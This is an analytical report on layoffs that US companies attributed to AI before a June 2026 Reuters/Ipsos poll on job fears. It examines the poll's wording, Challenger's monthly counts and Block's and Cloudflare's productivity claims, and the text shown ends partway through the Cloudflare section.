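# AI-attributed layoffs at large US companies before the June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll on jobs

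## The June 2026 poll and what it means to attribute a layoff to AI

Between October 2025 and early June 2026, more than a dozen large US companies, including Amazon, Block, Meta and Pinterest, announced job cuts that they or the press linked to artificial intelligence (AI). In the first days of June, Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos asked American adults how concerned they were that AI would put them or someone in their household out of work, and 53% were concerned. Reuters (2026) reported the result on June 10 in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, which said the poll "followed a wave of AI-related job cuts by major companies". The article named only one company that had made such cuts, the software firm Intuit, which had told staff in May that it would lay off 17% of its global workforce, partly to focus on its AI efforts.

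These two facts alone don't show that companies laid people off because of AI, or that the layoffs made Americans afraid. The companies may have had other reasons for the cuts, and the respondents may have been afraid already. Reuters itself pointed out that many of the cuts were at technology firms and that the United States had posted strong job gains in recent months.

### What Ipsos asked, and whom

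Ipsos (2026) published the questions with the answers. Between June 3 and June 8, it asked 4,531 adults, "How concerned are you, if at all, with the following?" and listed several items. The 53% figure comes from the household item, "The possibility that Artificial Intelligence (AI) will put me or someone in my household ...". Respondents answered as follows.

| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
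| Very concerned | 27% |
| Somewhat concerned | 25% |
| Not very concerned | 22% |
| Not at all concerned | 15% |
| Not sure | 8% |
| Skipped the question | 2% |

The 53% combines "very" and "somewhat" concerned. (The two figures in the table add up to 52 because Ipsos rounds each one separately.) Another 37% were not concerned, and the remaining 10% were unsure or gave no answer. The 37% combines 22% who were "not very" concerned and 15% who were not concerned at all. Reuters was slightly imprecise when it wrote that the whole 37% "did not worry about this at all", since people who are "not very" concerned may still worry somewhat.

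Almost half the sample chose "somewhat" or "not very", and Ipsos offered no neutral answer between them. People often choose a neutral answer when they can. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of American opinion on AI, including a recent one by the Pew Research Center in which 37% of respondents took the middle answer. Had Ipsos offered one, its own figures of 53% and 37% would probably both have been smaller. Roser also found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so almost any question would show considerable unease about AI, but the exact figure of 53% depends more on how Ipsos asked this one.

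The Ipsos household question asks about concern. It does not mention layoffs, name a company or set a time limit, so a respondent could have been thinking of next month or the next twenty years. None of the other questions Ipsos released mentions corporate layoffs either, though the firm withheld some questions. Someone could have answered "very concerned" after reading about Amazon, after watching a chatbot do part of their job, or without thinking of anything in particular.

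The question also covers the respondent's whole household. A retired man can worry about the daughter who lives with him, and one insecure job in a home with three adults can concern all three. Questions about a person's own job produce lower numbers. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported in September that 27% of workers polled by Gallup worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete. The two polls differ in population, wording and date, so their results can't be compared precisely, but the gap is a reason not to read the 53% as the share of workers who expect AI to take their job. More people worried about other people's jobs, with 75% in the same Ipsos poll concerned that AI would eliminate jobs in some professions. On the household question, Democrats were more worried than Republicans, while age and education made little difference.

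Ipsos drew its sample from KnowledgePanel, a standing group of people who complete about three surveys a month. According to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel® Sample Representativeness & Related Topics* (2025), the firm picks home addresses at random from the US Postal Service's list, offers $1 to encourage a response, and telephones some of the households that do not respond. Homes without internet access get a free tablet and a data plan. Random recruitment helps in a poll about technology because members of panels that anyone can join tend to be keener on new products than the general public, as DiSogra and colleagues found in 2011. Ipsos sells access to KnowledgePanel and so has an interest in praising it, but the recruitment method is sound.

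Ipsos weighted the June poll's answers so that the sample matched the adult population on gender, age, race and ethnicity, education, income, region, 2024 vote, party identification and other characteristics. It ran the survey only in English, which left out adults who would have needed another language.

The poll's margin of error is 1.5 percentage points, which Reuters rounded to 2. If Ipsos repeated the poll many times with new random samples, about 95% of the results would be within 1.5 points of what it would get by asking every adult. The margin depends almost entirely on the sample size, which was 4,531. The standard formula, 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 4,531), gives about 1.46 points, and a small correction for weighting raises that to 1.5.

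This margin covers only random sampling error. Polls can also be wrong because some kinds of people are less willing to join a panel or answer questions. In slides on the panel's accuracy, Ipsos (2026) cited 2023 work by Link and colleagues, who found that panel results differed from outside benchmarks by 3.3 points on average. No outside benchmark exists for how many people hold a fear, so the error in this case is unknown. But if the poll overstated the share by 3.3 points, the true figure would be just under 50%, so "about half of Americans", which is close to Reuters' headline, is safer than "a majority".

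### Three claims under one label

An AI-attributed job cut is one that the employer links to AI, or that is listed under AI in a count based on employers' statements. One such count is the monthly tally by Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. The term is narrower than "AI-related" and depends on what the employer said, whether or not AI caused the cut. It excludes jobs that a company decides not to fill, although unfilled jobs also affect people looking for work.

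Most of the numbers in circulation are for cuts that companies have announced but may take years to complete, or never complete. Reuters' *Companies cutting jobs as investments shift toward AI* (2026), a list that the agency updated on May 21, shows how mixed these numbers are. It has 28 entries, a dozen or so of them for companies based outside the United States. The computer maker HP planned to spread its cuts until the end of 2028, and the Japanese bank Mizuho over ten years. The largest entry was a cut of 20,000 jobs that the bank HSBC was still considering. The list still included a March report that Meta, the owner of Facebook, might cut up to 20% of its workforce, although Meta had announced a 10% cut in April. Another entry was for about 600 jobs in Meta's own AI division.

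Even when an employer attributes a layoff to AI, it may mean any of three things. One is that AI now does work that people used to do. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, said so in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), which announced a cut from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000: "A significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more".

An employer may instead be cutting its payroll to pay for AI. Meta's April announcement is the usual example. *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that the company told staff it would lay off about 8,000 people, partly to "offset the other investments we're making", in a year when it planned up to $135 billion of capital spending, mostly on data centers and chips.

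A company may also lay people off because it wants different people. In January, Pinterest announced that it would lay off less than 15% of its workforce and move resources to AI-focused roles and products, according to a regulatory filing described in *Fortune* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

These layoffs imply different risks for workers elsewhere. If software can do what Block's staff did, people who do similar work at other companies have reason to worry, and Dorsey predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. A company that cuts jobs to pay for data centers does not need an AI system that can do anyone's job. Those cuts depend on the company's budget and threaten whoever it thinks it can spare. When a company shifts spending toward AI products, the total number of jobs may stay about the same, but employees without the skills it needs could still lose theirs.

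The claims also need different evidence. Supporting Dorsey's claim would require knowing which tasks the software took over and whether the work was still done well with fewer people. Company accounts can show how payroll savings compare with spending on AI. Later hiring would show whether a company like Pinterest replaced one kind of employee with another.

In practice, companies combine these claims, or reporters do when summarizing them. The Reuters list attributes the cuts at Nike to a "profit push and automation" and those at the social media company Snap to streamlining and faster adoption of AI. The poll's household question does not separate the claims either. A person whose job was cut to pay for data centers could reasonably say that AI put them out of work, and so could a person whose tasks were taken over by a chatbot.

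### Stated reason and cause

A company's stated reason for a layoff is the explanation it gives in its own memo, filing, letter or earnings call. Those documents are good evidence of what the company said, and often the best available evidence of what its executives thought, but they are much weaker evidence of what caused the layoff. Saying that AI caused a layoff means that the company would have kept those jobs without AI, and nobody can observe what Block or Meta would have done without it.

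Dorsey's statement about Block's layoffs is about as direct as such statements get, and there are reasons to believe him. Block's gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 was 24% higher than a year earlier, and the company raised its 2026 forecast in the same letter, so he was not obviously using AI to explain away a crisis. Block had also invested heavily in AI tools and built its own, Goose.

But Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. Less than three weeks before Dorsey's letter to shareholders, *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported a smaller round of cuts without mentioning AI in the headline. Dorsey's letter gave no figures for the work that AI had taken over. This doesn't prove him wrong, since a company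 can have more staff than it needs and also have software that does some of their work. But the letter doesn't show how many of the 4,000 jobs were cut for each reason.

Executives also consider their audience when they explain layoffs. Block's shares rose more than 20% in early trading the next morning, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported, and other executives will have noticed. But investors don't always reward such announcements. Pinterest's shares fell nearly 10% after its own, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). Executives could also cite other causes. In October 2025 the Associated Press (2025) found companies blaming new tariffs, changes in consumer spending and corporate restructuring, while Amazon and others were redirecting money to AI. An employer afraid of public anger could even let software take over some work and call the layoffs a restructuring. A count of AI-attributed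 cuts can therefore be higher or lower than the number of jobs that AI eliminated.

Sometimes the link to AI comes from someone other than the employer. The sentence about "other investments" in Meta's memo does not contain the word AI, but Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) described the cuts as a way to offset "heavy spending on artificial intelligence". Given Meta's budget, that is a fair interpretation of the sentence, but it is the reporters' own. Workers make the link too. Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in New Jersey, told Reuters that she had recently lost a job writing letters to government officials and suspected that AI had played a role. She may be right, but a tally of employers' statements would not include her job loss unless the employer also attributed it to AI.

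The argument continued as more data came in. In August, *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (The Irish Times, 2026) still called the evidence "patchy". In October, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), in the trade publication Human Resources Director, reported that labor data did not support employers' claims.

How far the layoffs account for the 53% therefore can't be determined from the poll and the memos. It depends on how many job cuts employers had attributed to AI by the time Ipsos began polling. It also depends on which companies said that AI was doing the work, which were paying for data centers, and in which cases it was the press that linked the layoffs to AI. Other factors are whether the employment figures fit what the executives said or AI was often an excuse, and how worried Americans were before the wave of cuts began.

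## How many job cuts were attributed to AI, month by month

US employers attributed 87,714 announced job cuts to AI in the first five months of 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). That is 22% of the 397,755 cuts they announced for all reasons, and 60% more than the 54,836 they attributed to AI in all of 2025. Challenger published these figures on June 4, the day after Ipsos began its poll. When polling began, the latest published total was 49,135, which covered January through April.

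### How Challenger makes the count

The exchange operator CME Group (2026) describes Challenger's count as a tally of corporate layoff announcements that draws on state labor departments' records of mass layoffs. Challenger evidently uses other sources too. In July it counted 12 nursing jobs at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, citing a press release from the nurses' union and an article on the local news site Gothamist.

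Each job cut is counted under a single reason. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) divides that month's cuts among 18 reasons, including restructuring and a cattle shortage, and the 18 figures add up to the total of 52,881. Employers often give several reasons, so Challenger has to choose one. If a company announces a restructuring around AI in a weak market, its cuts could reasonably be counted under AI, restructuring or market conditions.

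Challenger, Gray & Christmas has tracked AI as a separate reason for job cuts since 2023. Its *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) counts cuts at the payments company Visa under AI. Visa said that it would shrink its workforce by 7% to become more efficient, with AI changing how its people work. The report lists 12 job cuts at the Montefiore hospital under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a heading for cases where an employer gives new technology as the main reason and only alludes to AI. The union said that Montefiore was replacing nurses with AI software. Hospital leaders called this misleading, and the hospital did not make clear which product it was using.

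That heading makes a large difference to comparisons between years. Challenger put 20,219 cuts under it in 2025, but only Montefiore's 12 in the first eight months of 2026. Employers had apparently become much more willing to name AI outright. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in August that their messaging had swung "from hedging to aggressively citing it". Adding the 20,219 cuts to those attributed to AI raises the 2025 total to 75,055, and the 87,714 cuts of January to May 2026 then exceed it by 17% instead of 60%. A change of wording therefore probably explains part of the increase. It can't explain all of it, because even with both headings counted, the monthly average almost tripled between 2025 and the first five months of 2026.

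The AI heading also covers more than jobs taken over by software. When the April figures came out, Andy Challenger told reporters that money for individual jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves (CBS News, 2026). A cut made to pay for data centers can therefore count as an AI cut if the employer explains it that way.

Challenger's monthly totals include more than the jobs Americans lost that month. The firm records the figure an employer announces, even if the cuts take years, and includes buyouts and early retirement. It lists each cut at the place of the layoff or at the company's headquarters, whichever the announcement gives, so some of the jobs may be abroad. Announced cuts can also include unfilled openings, according to CME Group's notes on the April figures (2026).

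The count also leaves out jobs that a company eliminates in small batches over a long period. A firm with twenty employees that lets two go is unlikely to announce it, and a large company can let contracts lapse without telling anyone. The biggest gap may be the jobs that companies decide not to fill. Challenger tallies hiring plans, which came to 80,472 jobs through May, up from 79,741 a year earlier, but that tally has no category for jobs that AI made unnecessary.

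### January to November 2026

| Month | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | about 4,700 | about 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | about 3,900 | about 9% |
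| October | 43,994 | about 1,300 | about 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is the original source of all these numbers. Trading Economics' *US Job Cuts at 3-Month High* gives the March figure for AI, and Challenger's own *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026) gives the June figure. Trading Economics' *US Job Cuts Rise in August* gives the total for all cuts in September. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, gives the figures for AI in November and for the year so far.

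The four approximate figures come from subtraction. Subtracting March, April and May from the total through May leaves 12,304 AI-attributed cuts for January and February together. AI accounted for 7% of January's cuts, or about 7,600 jobs, which leaves about 4,700 for February. The running totals likewise leave 5,226 for September and October together. November's figure was more than 16 times October's, so October's was at most 1,312 and September's was roughly 3,900.

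Employers attributed about five times as many cuts to AI in May as in January. AI was the most common reason in every month from March to July, but it became the most common reason for the year to date only in May. Through April, employers had attributed more cuts to market and economic conditions (53,058) than to AI.

The numbers were far smaller in earlier years. Employers attributed 12,742 cuts to AI in 2024, according to Eastern Mirror (2026), and Challenger's cumulative totals imply about 4,200 in 2023. The 2025 total was larger, but more than half of it came in October, when employers attributed 31,039 cuts to AI, according to Fortune (2025). In December they attributed 142. A few big announcements can largely determine a month's total, so a single month's figure is weak evidence of a trend.

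The share of cuts attributed to AI can also mislead, because it depends on how many people employers are laying off for other reasons. July had fewer AI-attributed cuts than March but a higher share, 33% against 25%, because total cuts in July were the lowest in two years. The 22% share for January to May is based on a more typical total. Total cuts were 43% lower than in the same months of 2025, when the federal government was cutting staff on a huge scale, but they were close to the 385,859 of early 2024.

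Technology companies drove the May record. They announced 38,242 cuts for all reasons, more than five times as many as transportation, the next-highest industry. Financial technology firms, which Challenger lists separately, announced another 5,731 and mentioned AI in announcing most of them. That month, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut 14% of its staff and attributed the cuts partly to AI, and the network equipment maker Cisco planned to cut nearly 4,000 jobs (CFO Dive, 2026).

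The count then fell from 38,579 in May to about 1,300 in October, partly because technology companies had finished their big layoffs. Their cuts fell to 6,103 in August, the lowest of the year to that point. Restructuring became the leading reason for job cuts that month, with 16,173. But technology companies announced slightly more cuts in September (10,799) than in July (9,867), while cuts attributed to AI across all industries fell by almost two thirds between those months. Employers in the sector were still laying people off but had largely stopped giving AI as the reason. Challenger could also have sorted the announcements differently, though nothing in its reports suggests a change of method.

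November's rebound came from outside technology. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put technology's cuts for all reasons at 6,949, so at least 14,043 AI-attributed cuts, two thirds of the month's total, must have come from other industries. Makers of consumer products led with 16,807 cuts, and insurers announced 5,711, the most on record for that industry. In remarks reprinted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger explained what had changed since the spring and said that both groups were tying AI and automation to long-term plans.

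Procter & Gamble probably accounts for much of this. It said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. The company is based in Ohio, where announced cuts rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. If Challenger counted the plan under AI, as Andy Challenger's remarks suggest, then much of the November figure consists of jobs that people will still be doing for months or years. May's figure also included plans of this kind, but fewer people would have had to wait until 2030 to learn whether they would lose their jobs.

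### The count beside all US layoffs

Many more Americans lose their jobs than Challenger's reports suggest. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers about the people they actually let go, found about 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in a typical month of 2025. The 97,006 cuts announced in May 2026 equal less than 6% of that figure, and the 38,579 that employers attributed to AI equal a little over 2%. AI-attributed cuts averaged 17,543 a month from January to May, or about 1%.

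The labor force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, is about 170 million people. The 87,714 cuts through May equal 0.05% of it, or about one person in 1,900.

These comparisons are rough because Challenger counts the job cuts employers say they plan to make, while the Bureau counts people in the United States who have already lost their jobs, including in layoffs that were never announced. Applying Challenger's 22% to the Bureau's 1.7 million, which would attribute about 370,000 layoffs a month to AI, would also be a mistake. The employers who announce cuts are mostly large, and in early 2026 an unusual number of them were technology companies. The share of unannounced layoffs that had anything to do with AI is unknown and could be higher or lower than 1%.

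New claims for unemployment benefits give a more current comparison. In early October, they were just under 200,000 a week, which Brown (2026), in *Labor Department marks low layoffs milestone*, described as historically low. That weekly figure was still higher than the 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of the year.

The Challenger count and weekly unemployment claims can move in opposite directions, although CME Group calls the count "basically a rehash" of the claims. Announced cuts rose 71% in November. At the start of December, *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added* (Horsley and Martin, 2026) reported that new claims had fallen to their lowest level in decades. Cuts announced under a plan that runs to 2030 need not produce any claims this winter. The official jobs report for November showed a loss of 6,000 jobs, according to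 AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). That figure is the net change in employment after new hires, so it can't be compared with Challenger's 75,321 either.

### The Reuters table as a second count

Reuters instead listed companies that announced layoffs. Its May 13 table, which it updated on May 21, had 26 entries for "AI-linked global layoffs" announced since October 2025. The foreign companies include the Australian software firm WiseTech, the German insurer Allianz and the Swedish bank SEB. The table also includes the long-term plans at HP and Mizuho, and cuts at the Belgian telecom company Proximus that will continue until 2030.

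Reuters gives no total. The 23 entries that have a number add up to about 75,500 jobs, using the upper figure of any range. HSBC's possible cuts are more than a quarter of that. US-based companies account for about 40,500, if Atlassian counts as Australian. Amazon has the largest share of these, with 16,000, and the other US companies total about 24,500.

The table also omits Coinbase, which had announced its cut in May and attributed it partly to AI, and Oracle, which also cut staff in this period. Meta's main entry has no job count, and adding the roughly 8,000 layoffs from April would raise the American total to about 48,500.

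The two counts can treat the same layoffs very differently. The largest American layoff on Reuters' list is the 16,000 job cuts Amazon announced in January, which Reuters describes as driven by AI and efficiency. Challenger attributed only about 7,600 cuts to AI that month across all employers, so it must have counted at least half of Amazon's cuts, and perhaps all of them, under other reasons.

| What is counted | Period | Jobs |
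|---|---|---|
| Reuters table, US companies without Amazon | October 2025 to May 13, 2026 | about 24,500 |
| Reuters table, all US companies | October 2025 to May 13, 2026 | about 40,500 |
| Challenger count, published before polling began | January to April 2026 | 49,135 |
| Reuters table, all companies | October 2025 to May 13, 2026 | about 75,500 |
| Challenger count | January to May 2026 | 87,714 |
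| Challenger count, without November 2025 | October 2025 to May 2026 | about 118,900 |

The largest of these figures is almost five times the smallest, although all of them describe AI-related job cuts before the poll. The choice of starting month matters nearly as much as the choice of list, because starting in October 2025 instead of January 2026 adds more than 31,000 cuts to Challenger's total. Challenger's count is the better guide to how many jobs American employers themselves linked to AI, since it includes many employers too small or obscure for a news agency's table. The Reuters table, which lists a couple of dozen familiar names with Amazon near the top, is closer to what a newspaper reader would have seen in those months.

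## Companies that said AI now does part of the work

Like Block, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and the business software company Salesforce said that AI was taking over work. Together, the three companies cut more than 9,000 jobs in 2025 and the first half of 2026. Block is the best test of the claim because its executives gave figures for what the tools had changed, and the company has since published results through September.

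### The argument for cutting once and early

Block owns Cash App, a payment and banking app, and Square, which processes payments for shops and restaurants. Its layoffs of February 26, 2026 were to reduce its staff from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Dorsey justified them as much by how he expected AI to improve as by what it could already do. In Block's letter to shareholders, he wrote that the tools' capabilities were "compounding faster every week". If so, a company that cut only the jobs AI could do in February would have to cut again by the summer.

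In a post on X quoted in American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning*, Dorsey said he could cut gradually "over months or years as this shift plays out" or act at once. He chose to act at once because repeated rounds are "destructive to morale". That worry is reasonable, because people who expect another round in three months start looking for other jobs, and those the company most wants to keep are often the first to find them.

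Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief, gave Estrada (2026) a similar account in *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*. She said that nobody at the top had set a percentage to cut. Leaders across the company drew up their own plans, which had to keep Block's platforms reliable, maintain its compliance and risk controls, and leave it able to build the products it had planned.

Block also cut jobs while its business was growing, which left it more money for severance than a company that is losing money would have. Its gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of earning it) grew faster each quarter in 2025 and reached $10.36 billion for the year. Laid-off employees received 20 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, six months of health coverage and $5,000.

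If Dorsey was right about the tools, his competitors would have to respond. The economist Anton Korinek said that once a few companies start, "competitive forces may induce others to follow suit" (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*).

American Banker reported that Block's shares, which had closed at $54.53 before the announcement, rose 16% the next day, less than their initial jump. The higher profit forecast probably contributed to the rise. Analysts at William Blair noted that the shares had lagged even though Block's gross profit was growing about three times as fast as its peers'. That gave Dorsey a reason unrelated to AI to do something drastic.

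### What the tools had changed

Ahuja's evidence came mostly from engineering. Block had been using Goose, its own AI agent, for about 18 months. Goose runs on large language models and handles tasks such as drafting emails and automating routine work. Ahuja told Estrada that productivity per engineer had risen 40% since September. She also said a team using the new tools had built a credit risk model in a fraction of the full quarter it used to take.

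A 40% gain in output per engineer is too small to account for Block's cut. With that gain, 71 engineers can do the work of 100, so the company can manage with 29% fewer engineers. Block cut its staff by over 40%, and to keep output level after a 40% cut, each remaining person has to do 67% more. Even if recruiters, lawyers and support agents had all gained as much as the engineers, the tools would have made up for the loss of about 2,900 of the more than 4,000 jobs.

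Ahuja acknowledged that Block's remaining employees would take on more of the work in the near term, though Dorsey could answer that he was planning for the following year's tools. On the February earnings call, executives said that some of the company's AI projects were "nearly fully rolled out" and others were at an earlier stage, according to American Bazaar.

*Is Block's Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether*, by the human-resources analyst Josh Bersin (2026), cites a Business Insider article in which seven employees were interviewed and none was clear about how the transformation would happen. Seven people out of 10,000 is a tiny sample, and few employees at any company know the whole plan. The case of a worker named O'Brien, whom Fortune (2026) interviewed two days after the announcement, is more telling. She had been working on Goose, in a team that was rapidly releasing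 new automations, and Block laid her off too. Dorsey's plan depended on more of that work, so software had hardly made it unnecessary.

Block published stronger figures on May 7, in the shareholder letter attached to its *Form 8-K* (2026). By mid-April, each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to the company's live software as in January. A tool called Builderbot was making 15% of those changes, with a person only giving the final approval. The rate of incidents after a change was over 70% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier, and over 40% lower than in the previous quarter.

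The first of these figures partly reflects the layoffs, because a company with fewer engineers has more changes per engineer even if the total stays the same. But the layoffs can't explain the whole figure. If Block cut 40% of its engineers, in line with the rest of the company, the total number of changes would still have risen by about half. Block has not said how many engineers it laid off, and a count of changes gives a one-line correction the same weight as a new product, but the figure is still hard to explain without the tools.

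The drop in incidents is weaker evidence for the layoffs because most of the first quarter had passed before the cuts took effect, and Block credited a broader push for reliability as well as AI. The drop does count against the fear that faster, AI-written code would make Cash App and Square less reliable.

Builderbot's 15% is the most direct evidence in the letter because it measures work that software did with almost no human help. But it is well below 40% and covers only programming.

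### Why $2 million per employee proves little

Ahuja cited Block's gross profit per employee in response to those who thought AI was a convenient label for ordinary cost-cutting. She told Estrada that it was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed near that level as the staff grew to around 13,000. It then rose to roughly $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and it would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets.

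Block forecast a gross profit of $12.20 billion for 2026, or about $2 million for each of 6,000 employees. But this ratio can rise either because profit grows or because the number of employees falls. The table shows the effect of changing each one separately, with staff rounded to 10,000 before the layoffs and 6,000 after.

| Case | Gross profit | Staff | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
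| 2025 | $10.36 billion | 10,000 | $1.04 million |
| 2026 forecast without the layoffs | $12.20 billion | 10,000 | $1.22 million |
| 2025 profit with the smaller staff | $10.36 billion | 6,000 | $1.73 million |
| 2026 forecast with the smaller staff | $12.20 billion | 6,000 | $2.03 million |

Growth in gross profit alone would have raised Block's gross profit per employee by 18%. The layoffs alone would have raised it by 67%, even if nobody at Block had ever used AI. Block calculates gross profit before subtracting most salaries, including those of engineers and managers. When it lays off an engineer, customers keep paying for what that engineer built, so gross profit per employee rises immediately.

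Profit per employee also depends on what a company sells, and Block was making more loans. In the last quarter of 2025, its gross profit was $561 million higher than a year earlier, and $384 million of the increase came from the part of the business that includes consumer lending, according to Block's figures. A $200 loan through an app takes about as much staff time as a $100 loan, so a growing loan book can raise profit per employee without any change in how employees work.

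Lending also inflates the ratio, because Block does not subtract unpaid loans when it calculates gross profit. Its losses on loans, transactions and other consumer debts rose 65.6% to $601.7 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*).

### Had Block simply hired too many people?

Block's critics attributed the February layoffs to the company's earlier management decisions rather than to AI. American Bazaar quotes an X user who pointed out that Block grew from 3,900 employees in December 2019 to 12,500 in December 2022. Most of those 8,600 additional employees joined during the pandemic technology boom, and the layoffs removed just under half that number. Another commenter said that Block had built "two parallel company structures" and was now merging them, which would mean the layoffs were correcting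 a management mistake.

Dorsey replied on X that Block had "over-hired during COVID", partly because it ran Square and Cash App as separate organizations, but said it had corrected that structure in 2024. He wrote that blaming overhiring alone "misses all the complexity", because Block had since expanded into lending, banking and installment payments and wanted to become more efficient.

In late 2023, when Block had 13,000 employees, Jack Dorsey wrote that its growth as a company had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue", which makes the overhiring hard to minimize. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* quotes the message and lists the layoffs that followed, about 1,000 in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Ahuja's ratio implies instead that the business kept pace with the staff in those years, because profit per employee held steady. Dorsey's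 version deserves more weight because he was writing at the time and had no AI-related layoffs to defend.

But overhiring doesn't explain everything either. At its 2019 ratio of one employee for every $500,000 of gross profit, Block would have needed more than 20,000 people in 2025. It had about half that many. Much of the rise in output per person came too early for AI to explain, since gross profit per employee had already reached $750,000 in 2024, when Block had only just begun to use Goose internally. Earlier layoffs and growth in lending are likelier causes of that first increase. AI tools probably mattered more from late 2025, when the engineering figures began to improve.

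Block therefore seems to have had both surplus staff and useful software, which together made layoffs easier to decide on. A manager who already suspects that a team is too big needs less proof that an AI tool can do part of its job.

### Block since the layoffs

Block's results have not suffered so far from the departure of 4,000 people. The company raised its forecast for 2026 gross profit from $12.20 billion in February to $12.33 billion in May, and to $12.63 billion by November. If those people had been doing work that Block still needed and software could not do, its results should have suffered. In August, Dorsey said that the company was developing and releasing products faster with about half the staff, and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

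Third-quarter gross profit was $3.24 billion, up 22% from a year earlier. Cash App had 60 million monthly users in September, a million more than in December. Square's gross profit grew 14%, twice the rate of late 2025. These are signs that customers did not notice much decline in service, though some effects of thin staffing, such as neglected maintenance, can take years to appear.

Block's spending on product development fell 11% in the quarter while gross profit rose. The Taiwanese business outlet 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) took this as a sign that AI and automation were making up for the lost staff. But gross profit rose largely because of lending, and an 11% fall in spending is modest for a company that has lost over 40% of its people. Perhaps Block cut other departments more than product development, or spent part of the savings on AI and on pay for those who stayed.

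Lower costs contributed less to Block's profits than the size of its layoffs suggests. Its adjusted operating income, a measure of profit that leaves out restructuring and some other costs, rose by $443 million from a year earlier, to $923 million. Gross profit rose by about $578 million and losses on loans and payments rose by about $238 million, for a net gain of about $340 million. The remaining $100 million or so must have come from lower spending elsewhere. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) slightly overstates the role of lending by crediting it "almost entirely" for the improvement, but lending clearly mattered more than payroll.

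Block recorded $495 million in restructuring costs through September. It expects the layoffs to save $800 million to $900 million a year, which would still cover those costs in about seven months. Its shares closed at $87.63 on November 4, according to the Slovak financial site SmartArena's *Block* (2026), 61% above their price just before the February announcement.

On the same day, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs. Baller Alert, citing Business Insider, says that the cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations, and that Block did not disclose how many people lost their jobs. The internal message did not mention AI by name, but it referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" and letting employees focus on more complex work.

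Dorsey told staff and shareholders in February that a single large cut would spare them further rounds, and the new round weakens that argument. His belief that the tools would keep improving holds up better, if the "better tools" really are doing the routine tasks. The two claims were always in some tension, because if AI improves every week, no single cut can be the last.

Block was hiring to expand its field sales team in the first quarter, while thousands of other employees were leaving. Ahuja said in March that the company had no fixed limit on headcount and expected to recruit salespeople and engineers who work on AI.

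Block has also begun to sell the kind of AI tools that it credits for its smaller staff. Dorsey introduced Builderlab, a platform where people at other companies can work with AI agents, and Shaju and Srivastava report that Block expected its first direct revenue from AI tools in the fourth quarter. Block now has a reason to persuade customers, as well as shareholders, that it runs better with half the people. Its statements may still be true, but the productivity figures all come from Block.

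### Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which helps websites load quickly and protects them from attacks, announced on May 7 that it would cut more than 1,100 jobs. It had 5,156 full-time employees at the end of 2025, and the layoffs affected about 20% of its workforce, according to IBTimes UK's *Agentic AI Era*.

The founders, Prince and Zatlyn, explained the decision in an email to staff, which they also published on the company's blog as *Building for the future*. "The way we work at Cloudflare has fundamentally changed," they wrote. The one figure they gave in support was a rise of more than 600% in the company's use of AI over three months. As at Block, business was good. First-quarter revenue was $639.8 million, against analysts' expectations of $621.9 million, and executives said the cuts were not due to employees' performance or short-term financial pressure, American Bazaar reported. Investors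 reacted less favorably than Block's had, and the shares fell.

Growth of 600% means that Cloudflare's staff used AI seven times as much as before. The figure doesn't measure how much work they got done with it. Usage can rise that much because a tool has become useful, because managers told employees to use it, or because employees hardly used it before.

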